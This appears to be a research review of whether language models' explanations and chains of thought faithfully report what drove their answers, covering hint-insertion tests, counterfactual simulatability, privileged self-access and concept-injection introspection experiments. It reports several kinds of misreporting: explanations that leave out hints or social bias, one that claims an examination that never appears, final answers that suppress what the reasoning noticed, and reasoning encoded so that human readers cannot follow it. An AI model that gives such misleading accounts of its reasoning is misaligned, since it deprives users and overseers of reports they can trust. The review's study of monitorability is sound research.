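A change in wording might simply lead a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, in which case its reasoning would be faithful but based on faulty recall. Arcuschin and colleagues give two reasons to think this is not the whole explanation. For the typical model, in 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model switched arguments with no inconsistency in the facts. Probes could also partly predict the lean towards "yes" or "no" from activations recorded before the reasoning began. Most of the other pairs did contain inconsistent facts, and the explanation for those remains open.

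Ambiguous questions could account for every case found in the best reasoning models, so the lowest rates should be treated with caution. Arcuschin and colleagues removed such questions in several rounds, which lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, but they estimate that about 2% of the remaining data is still ambiguous. That is far too little to account for GPT-4o-mini's result.

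They also found reasoning that described work the model hadn't shown. A problem from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition, asks for which powers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tried one combination for n = 2, which failed. It then stated that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. No such examination appeared, although the final answer, n = 1, was correct. When asked about that step in a separate conversation, the same model classified it as invalid. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often.

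### Comparing the reasons given with the causes

A contradiction shows that something is wrong with an explanation but may not reveal what it left out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that can reveal such omissions. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

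Their method extends this comparison to every concept in a question. GPT-4o lists the concepts, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and calculate two figures for each concept:

- **Effect:** how far the probabilities of the answers shift when that concept changes.
- **Mention rate:** the share of explanations implying that the concept influenced the answer.

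The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and their mention rates. A score of 1 means mention rates rise exactly in line with effects, and a negative score means the explanations tend to mention less influential concepts more often.

On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, with margins of error too wide to rank the models. One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They all cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor using these explanations to look for errors would have checked her vital signs instead of her mental state.

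The method also uncovered a previously unreported omission in GPT-4o's explanations. A question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it was impossible to say, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it frequently chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements about social groups. If so, the refusal was sensible, but the explanations left out part of the reason for it.

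GPT-3.5 had the highest score on these questions about social groups, but Matton and colleagues observe that its omissions more often concealed social bias, which may be more harmful than concealing a safety measure. The scores are therefore not a sufficient basis for choosing a model. The results also depend on GPT-4o making clean edits, but the researchers found that it sometimes made mistakes.

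### Reports about the model's own state

Models also report on their own condition, such as being uncertain or stuck, and someone running an automated task might use these reports to judge how it is going. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested such reports by changing only the wording around a task. He told GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new objection. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 to 7.

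The models could also use a tool described as relieving "processing strain" by clearing internal caches. It only returned a message saying the reset was complete. After the models used it, their strain ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated", with a rating of 5, to "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3. None of the 200 runs across all versions of the experiment succeeded.

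The models chose when to use the relief tool, so they may have used it when their ratings were at a peak and likely to fall anyway. Szeider therefore gave them a neutral tool for checking the system's status in other runs. After the models used it, ratings fell by 0.57 points for Grok 4, 0.30 for Gemini and 0.08 for GPT-5.1, and did not change for Claude. The relief tool's description seems to explain most of the difference between the two tools, since it had about the same effect when the tool returned a neutral message. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.1, because it initially rated its strain at only about 2, and its fall of 0.38 points after using the relief tool was not significantly larger than its fall after using the neutral one.

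Szeider points out that the ratings may not have been false. The tool's description might have altered the model's internal processing, and the ratings might have tracked that change, just as a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill is telling the truth when he says so. Szeider's experiment can't rule this out, and he concludes only that the ratings are unreliable as evidence of how the task is going.

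In one version of the experiment, Szeider told the models to base their ratings solely on whether submissions were succeeding, and said that the tools' language about strain was cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after the models used the relief tool. Whatever happened inside those models, the ratings were wrong by the definition they had been given. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool in this version.

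### Whether leaving something out makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava object that the inserted-hint experiment treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose explanations omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases, and then looked for signs that the explanations were better than this figure suggests.

First, they generated many explanations for each question and calculated how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. If each attempt mentions it with probability p, the chance for k attempts is:

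chance of at least one mention = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

One of the models mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the hint had shaped the reasoning all along and that single explanations happened to omit it. But the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 89% even if each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. A clinician reads one explanation, so she would usually see no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that only 36% of the mentions their automated judge reported were real. Such errors inflate this result in particular, because one false detection is enough for a set of 16 attempts to count as mentioning the hint.

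Their second piece of evidence is stronger. They took reasoning that the model had written when given the hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and inserted it after the original question with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer still rose, so the written reasoning helped to cause the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made.

The professor's remark led the model to write an argument for C, and the argument then made C more likely. The explanation therefore describes a real part of the process, but it fails Mayne and colleagues' test of whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers. A reader who sees only the argument would wrongly expect the same answer without the professor's remark.

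Some hints may also be too slight to deserve a mention. If a model is split 51 to 49 between two diagnoses, almost any detail could change its answer, and a fair summary of its reasons might leave out the one that did. But leaving out a hint that raises the probability of an answer from 5% to 95% is a serious failure. An experiment with one run per version counts both cases equally. Repeated runs can separate them, as can measuring the size of each effect, as Matton and colleagues do. The defence is less convincing for hints such as a tag containing the answer key, which few people would call slight. The small models hardly ever mentioned that tag, even over many attempts.

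The experiment becomes less informative as models learn to ignore hints, because only changed answers count. Each of Young's models answered 2,988 questions with hints. MiniMax-M2.5, which resisted the hints best, still changed about 20% of its answers to match them, leaving some 600 cases to examine. If a model changed only 1%, there would be about 30 cases, and the margin of error on the acknowledgement rate could reach 18 percentage points. A larger share of those changes would also be due to chance. Such a model would be safer to use around misleading hints, but the test would provide little evidence of whether it reports what does influence it.

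### How readable written reasoning is now

Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what matters about the model's behaviour. This is less demanding than requiring a complete account of the computation. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even when it is not fully faithful, as long as it is related closely enough to the behaviour people want to catch.

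The models Young tested include several released between late 2025 and early 2026. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, although final answers may just be short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a clinician whose software displays only the final answer never sees the most useful evidence.

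Developers can train models to disclose more of what influenced their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that reduced the share of undetected influences from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava doubt how far such results generalise, because the examples used for testing closely resembled those used in training. A model could learn to mention professors and answer keys without becoming more likely to mention a patient's age.

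Models' written reasoning could also become harder to read. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded information in their reasoning in a way human readers could not interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues are concerned about latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps in its activations instead of writing them down where a reader could check them.

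Arcuschin and colleagues think that, for the models they tested, written reasoning is more useful for rejecting answers than for approving them. The clinician has good grounds to discard the diagnosis if the chain of thought gets the patient's age wrong or defers to the clinician's own guess of angina. If the reasoning seems medically sound, she still has to check the diagnosis in some other way.

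## The case for questioning the model directly

Researchers who inserted hints or looked for contradictions were trying to find bad explanations, and they found many. They didn't measure how much a reader learns from an ordinary one. An explanation that omits one cause can still name another correctly, so the clinician might learn something about her model from reading it. The case for asking the model depends on how much she learns and how little effort it takes.

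### What asking offers

Asking the model takes one more message, which is far less work than drawing and reading an attribution graph, and it works on models whose developers keep the weights secret. Mayne and colleagues also value being able to ask follow-up questions. The clinician could ask whether a different electrocardiogram result would have changed the answer, or have the model explain the diagnosis again in words her patient would understand.

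A model's explanation can also describe a rule that simple tests miss. For example, changing one feature at a time may not reveal that the model requires any two of three features, but an explanation could give that rule in a dozen words. The clinician would still have to check it, though that takes far less work than searching through every combination of features. The explanation can also include factors that testers had not thought to vary.

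These advantages matter little if the replies are uninformative. Researchers have tested whether the replies are informative by measuring how well a model's explanation predicts its next answer.

### From eagles to penguins

If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a measurement. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question and explain the answer, then had language models write up to ten related questions. Human judges decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. The score, which they called precision, covers only the questions for which it implied one:

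precision = implied answers that match the model's actual answers / all implied answers

In one case, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said the opposite. The explanation was reasonable, but it gave the reader a false idea of how the model would answer.

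Precision on yes–no questions was about 80%. As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues also made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. Precision also had almost no correlation with how convincing people found the explanation (about 0.02 at most), although the raters agreed with one another reasonably well.

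The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because a reader who knew only the original answer might also have predicted most of the related ones. Some of the questions also tested the model's knowledge more than its reasoning. Mayne and colleagues point to an example in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. The related question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, and nobody can predict the answer without guessing the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

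### How much explanations add

Mayne and colleagues dealt with both problems by measuring how much predictions improved after the predictor read the explanation, and by using related questions that differed from the original in only a few details. They tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in January 2026. The questions came from six standard data sets on patients, employees, incomes and bank customers, plus a set of traffic dilemmas. Each of the seven supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. For each pair, the procedure was:

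1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual input. In the six data sets, this is another record that differs in one or two details.
3. A separate language model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first answer, and predicts the answer to the second question.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation in front of it.
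5. The researchers put the second question to the original model and compare its answer with the predictions.

The rise in accuracy from step 3 to step 4 is the simulatability gain. Because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, they divide the gain by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

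Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor gets 720 of 1,000 answers right without the explanations and 804 with them. The normalised gain is (0.804 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.084 / 0.28 = 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% would also give 30%. This is a net figure. With the explanations, the predictor might have corrected 120 wrong answers but got 36 wrong that it had previously got right.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. The table gives averages over five predictors, and its last column shows how often all five were wrong after reading the explanation.

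| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

For the better models, explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors and left roughly one prediction in five wrong. Some of the remaining errors, but fewer than half, were unavoidable because a model that varies its answers at random can't be predicted perfectly. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% from using the model's explanations.

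Short explanations written for the user were also more helpful than the full chain of thought, at least for the Qwen 3 models, whose chains of thought were more than five times as long. The gain rose during the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant in Olmo 3, the one family whose training Mayne and colleagues could follow. Training on human approval may encourage smooth explanations, but in this family the later training as a whole didn't make them less informative.

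The predictors were language models, and a person might learn more or less from the same text. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, because they were already right nearly 80% of the time. A clinician who knows her model well may therefore gain less than the headline figures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar before-and-after test with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

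### Where explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 9% for the leading companies' models. These figures include some cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

GPT-5.2's explanation was clearly to blame in a traffic dilemma where a car could either go straight into a concrete barrier, killing the people inside, or swerve into pedestrians who were crossing on a red signal. The model chose to go straight, explaining that swerving creates a new danger for people outside the car and that a car that can't brake should generally keep its course. This reasoning applied equally when the men and women changed places, so a careful reader would have predicted the same choice with some confidence,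 but the model swerved.

Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with a normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes questions. They made predictions worse for some models, including Gemma 3 12B, which scored −30%. Part of the low average may be an artefact, because the test can't give credit for an explanation that is true but doesn't help a predictor. In another dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to choose something, which could be true.

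Misleading explanations also occurred on ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 a year, and said this was mainly because she was a manager. When the woman was described as Black and divorced instead, it predicted that she earned $50,000 or less. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both details changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered.

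In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when sensitive attributes such as race, sex or age changed. They misled more often when education or occupation changed. In the breast-cancer data, they were 1.8 times as likely to mislead when one patient had received radiation therapy and the other hadn't. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations mislead mostly because models have trouble putting complicated judgements into words, and less because they hide bias. Their data sets gave the models little incentive to hide bias or anything else, so this conclusion may not apply to situations that do.

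### Whether a model explains itself better than another model could

Any sensible explanation, even one the model didn't write, could produce some of the gain. Without an explanation, predictors too often expected a small change in the question to change the answer, and any argument for the original answer might correct this. So it matters whether models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outside observer couldn't get from their inputs and outputs.

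Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the first influential test. They trained Llama 70B, an open-weight model, to predict simple properties of its own responses, such as whether a number would be even or what the second letter would be, without writing out the reply or any reasoning. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same facts about Llama. If Llama had only learned patterns from the training examples, GPT-4o should have learned them at least as well. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

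More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on responses from a Claude model. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, although nobody had trained it on questions about the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes its likely response, then works out the property it was asked about. For example, if asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in an early layer and "u" in a later one.

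This is good evidence of privileged access, but the access is narrow. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Predicting an answer is also different from explaining it, since Llama could correctly predict that its reply would begin with "Fu" without having any information about why.

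Mayne and colleagues adapted the test to explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had joined less than three years earlier, while Claude emphasised that her pay was low for her age and education. In the counterfactual version, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude predicted that she would leave, as their own explanations implied. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

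On average, the models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5) of normalised gain. Access to a private chain of thought can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma 3 models don't write one.

### A stricter definition

Researchers disagree about what counts as self-knowledge in a model. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. In one of their examples, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and used it to correctly infer its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program draws each token.

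Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard for introspection is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would call a process introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any method available to an outsider that takes no more computation.

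Song and colleagues tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and an obscure video-game creature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. When models judged both their own sentences and those of other models, they did no better than chance and were no more accurate on their own.

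However, temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The program applies it after the last layer, when it turns the model's scores into probabilities, so the setting does not directly affect the activations. The model can infer it only from the text, as an outsider would. These results are a fair criticism of the lightweight definition, but they provide little evidence about whether a model has access to the reasons for a diagnosis, which do pass through its layers. Song and colleagues accept that larger models may do better, and cite the work on Llama and GPT-4o as evidence of privileged access.

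*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that another 2025 paper by Song and co-authors found that some smaller models could not introspect about their knowledge of language. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* still described privileged access in language models as debated.

### What so small an advantage implies

Mayne and colleagues report the advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations in points of normalised gain, which makes it look larger than it is. Predictors were already right about 72% of the time, so an extra 1.7 to 4.3 points means roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand. Explanations by unrelated models delivered about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what a reader learns from a self-explanation is what any capable model would say in defence of the same answer.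 Models trained on similar text have probably learned similar ideas about heart disease, so one model's explanation can often help a reader predict another's answers.

Even the remaining tenth can be interpreted more modestly. The models that wrote the substitute explanations were explaining their own answers, not the original model's, and hadn't had a chance to study its behaviour. The comparison therefore shows that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, but not that a well-informed outsider couldn't supply the same information. A stronger test would first train an outside model on many of the original model's answers, as in the experiment with Llama and GPT-4o, and then ask it for explanations.

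The clinician wants to predict the model's answers, so an explanation that helps her do so is useful wherever the information came from. Asking the model itself costs no more than asking a rival model, and its advantage will matter most when the model weighs the evidence in an unusual way. That advantage was 4 points in the heart-disease data and less than 1 point in the traffic dilemmas.

She shouldn't treat the model's explanation as a first-hand report of its internal workings. If she has one particular question, such as whether the answer would be the same for a man of 44, running that input takes about as much effort as asking for an explanation, and it answers the question directly. Asking has no advantage in that case by the standard that Song and colleagues propose. It becomes worthwhile when she could run thousands of inputs and needs to know where to start.

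### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues would add another standard, actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They suggest that a medical model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could also give arguments for different conclusions, so that a group of people considers more possibilities before settling on one. To test whether this works, they propose comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, including how accurate the decisions are, how long they take and how often people wrongly override the model, but they haven't yet run such an experiment.

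Their view of faithfulness seems inconsistent at first. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". But they also recommend evaluating explanations as arguments rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer, and an argument can be sound even if it played no part in the decision.

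A model's explanation can help a clinician learn about a patient even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what caused the model's answer. If she orders an electrocardiogram because the model mentioned chest pain, the test is a good idea as long as chest pain warrants it. But she needs a faithful explanation to predict the model's other diagnoses.

The proposed experiments would also have to measure the quality of decisions rather than how helpful people say the explanations were, because wrong answers can come with persuasive explanations.

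### Why a good average doesn't vouch for one explanation

Suppose the clinician learns that her model's explanations have a normalised gain of 35%, and then reads one of them. She can infer from the average that explanations of this kind help more often than they harm, but not whether this one helps or harms. She can't judge that by how convincing it seems either, as Chen and colleagues showed.

The model's stated confidence may be a slightly better guide to how useful its explanation is. Explanations by Claude Opus 4.5 raised predictors' accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model claimed high confidence and by 9 when it claimed medium confidence, though this too is a difference between averages. Stated confidence does not indicate whether the diagnosis is correct, because across the 18 models, answers given with high confidence were correct no more often than the rest.

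Her questions may also differ from those used to calculate the average. The gain varied sevenfold between subjects, and in a test of Qwen 3 32B it shrank as the second patient differed from the first in more details. She is most likely to ask for reasons when a diagnosis surprises her, and surprising answers may well be the ones models explain worst. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average-case measure may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

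### Asking and then checking

She can, however, check the explanation in front of her, by treating it as a prediction about what the model will do. In the heart-disease case, she could proceed as follows:

1. **Ask for the deciding factor.** A general request for reasons invites a list of everything relevant. It is better to ask which detail, if it had been different, would have changed the answer. Suppose the model names the chest pain.
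2. **Write down what this implies.** Without chest pain, the same man should get the answer "no". A man of 44 with the same chest pain should still get "yes", since the model gave age no weight. She should do this before seeing any results, because almost any outcome can seem consistent with a vague explanation afterwards.
3. **Run each changed description in a fresh conversation.** In the old one, the model's earlier answer and explanation are part of the input, and could push it towards an answer that fits them. The request should otherwise match the original, so if she first asked only for a diagnosis, she should do so again.
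4. **Repeat and compare.** As in any behavioural test, she needs several runs of each version, including the original.

Adding a version without chest pain to the earlier invented results for age might give:

| Description | Answer the explanation implies | "Yes" in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, age 64 | Yes | 19 |
| No chest pain, age 64 | No | 2 |
| Chest pain, age 44 | Yes | 3 |

The explanation correctly cited chest pain, which the model needed to answer "yes", but it left out age, which the model needed just as much. If she had tested only the factor the model named, the explanation would have seemed correct and she would have gone on to misjudge her younger patients. So she should always change at least one thing the explanation doesn't mention, preferably one that would worry her if it mattered.

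She can then tell the model what happened and ask again. It might reply that it treats chest pain as a sign of heart disease only in men over sixty. This reply deserves no more trust than the last one, because a model can easily produce a new reason to fit an awkward fact. But it is specific enough to test by comparing the model's answers for men aged 58 and 62.

With simple software, she can run each description twenty times in a few minutes, but the check covers only the changes she tries. Even if an explanation passes every test, the model might have produced it from general medical knowledge that happens to match its behaviour, rather than from anything it retained about how it reached this diagnosis.

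## Whether a model's reports draw on its internal processing

Suppose the model's report gives the patient's age as the deciding factor in its diagnosis, and the clinician's tests confirm this. The report is accurate, but the model may have based it on general medical knowledge that age is a risk factor for heart disease. In that case, it would probably cite age even when age had not affected the diagnosis.

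A self-report is grounded if the internal process it describes helped to cause it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. Grounding matters in practice because the clinician can't test every report. A guess from general knowledge is accurate only when the model behaves as a textbook would suggest, so it can't warn her of unusual behaviour.

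To show that a report is grounded, researchers have to change the internal process and check whether the report changes with it. Changing the prompt isn't enough. If the clinician added "ignore the patient's age", both the diagnoses and the explanations would probably change, but the model could write the new explanations from the instruction alone, without any information about how it had reached the diagnoses. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing. A model can also infer facts about itself from its own output, such as its temperature setting from a sentence it has just written.

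### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided both problems by changing the activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the method, which he first published in October 2025:

1. He gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activation just before its reply. He then subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words, which leaves a pattern specific to bread.
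2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations. He asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, he adds the pattern to the activations at one layer: new activation = old activation + strength × concept pattern.
4. Another language model judges the reply. To count as a success, it has to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought and name the right concept, and the claim has to come before the first mention of the concept.

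The requirement about order excludes cases in which the model could have learned of the injection from its own words. For example, when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then produced the word in the middle of its sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the commercial models he tested claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

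Lindsey also checked whether the injection just made the model more likely to say "yes". He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the number of "yes" answers didn't rise. The pattern might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a pattern might have been the easiest way to raise the subject. So in one version he told Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

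The successes are evidence that some reports depend on internal states. But the models failed about four times in five even under the conditions where they did best. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply denied detecting a thought and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When he did not explain the experiment and simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. The successful replies also contained claims that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt like an intrusion. Lindsey warns that models may make up such details.

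Another of his experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the experiment but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence, and Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. Injecting a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the substituted reply.

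The model's claim about its intention therefore depended partly on activations from before the word appeared, as a grounded report should. But when the model accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so a single reply can combine a grounded claim that the answer was intended with an invented explanation of why.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

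Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they report that the models often detected an injection but seldom identified it. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Like Lindsey's models, Qwen and Llama never claimed to detect a thought when there was no injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

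Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept 4,733 times, and in three-quarters of these cases the concept was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things whatever concept the researchers had injected. If they had partial information about that concept, their mistakes should often have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

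Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have an internal signal that something is unusual, but the signal doesn't identify the concept. On this account, a model names the right concept only because the injected pattern also makes it more likely to say that word. Their other results fit this account. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, Qwen detected it about as often but, at the later layers, mentioned the concept much less. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With an injection at layer 35, a wrong guess typically appeared after about 12 words and a correct one after about 43, as if the pattern took time to push the model away from its default guess.

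When a model with an injected thought says "yes", it has detected one, that answer isn't strong evidence by itself. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say so about itself, which suggests a bias towards "yes" on questions of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where the two rates differed. At one of these, Qwen still said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so the bias doesn't explain the whole result.

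Other researchers think the models have more information about the concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers favoured "yes" and this signal weakened only in the last layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

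Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also measured how well the model could identify which of nine concepts they had injected. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information. The model achieved 0.61 bits normally and 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum, with the extra prompting. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected pattern raises the probability of the word for its concept, which could produce the same result without the model recognising anything about its state.

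Results also depend on the model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that the model could detect injected thoughts with many different prompts and no false alarms, but detection was strongest when it was playing the assistant character learned in later training. Lindsey similarly found that models without this later training claimed to detect thoughts whether or not he had injected any.

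Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters did not detect changes to their own computation. He altered activations, attention components or sparse-autoencoder features while the models worked on ordinary test questions, and asked them whether their computation had changed. Given one altered and one unaltered run, the models' reports would have identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet a linear probe could detect the intervention from the activations, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75% in the two models where he had adjusted the strength of the alteration most carefully.

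One of Ferrara's models always gave the same answer to the yes–no question, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after he altered the model. This shows that a model can contain information about its own processing and fail to report it. His result doesn't refute those of researchers who found detection, because they used much larger models and altered them in different ways.

According to Ferrara, Singh and colleagues found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. If so, a model that correctly reports an injected thought may be detecting that something is out of place without representing it as a fact about itself. Lindsey's definition of introspection requires such a representation, and he acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence for it.

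### Which representations a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which offers a possible explanation of why models might be able to report some of their internal states but not others. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for an internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later in the text. They measured this effect at each layer and averaged it over 1,000 varied prompts to pick out concepts the model is ready to mention if the occasion arises, rather than words that one particular prompt calls for.

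In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the pattern for "soccer" was prominent in its activations. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

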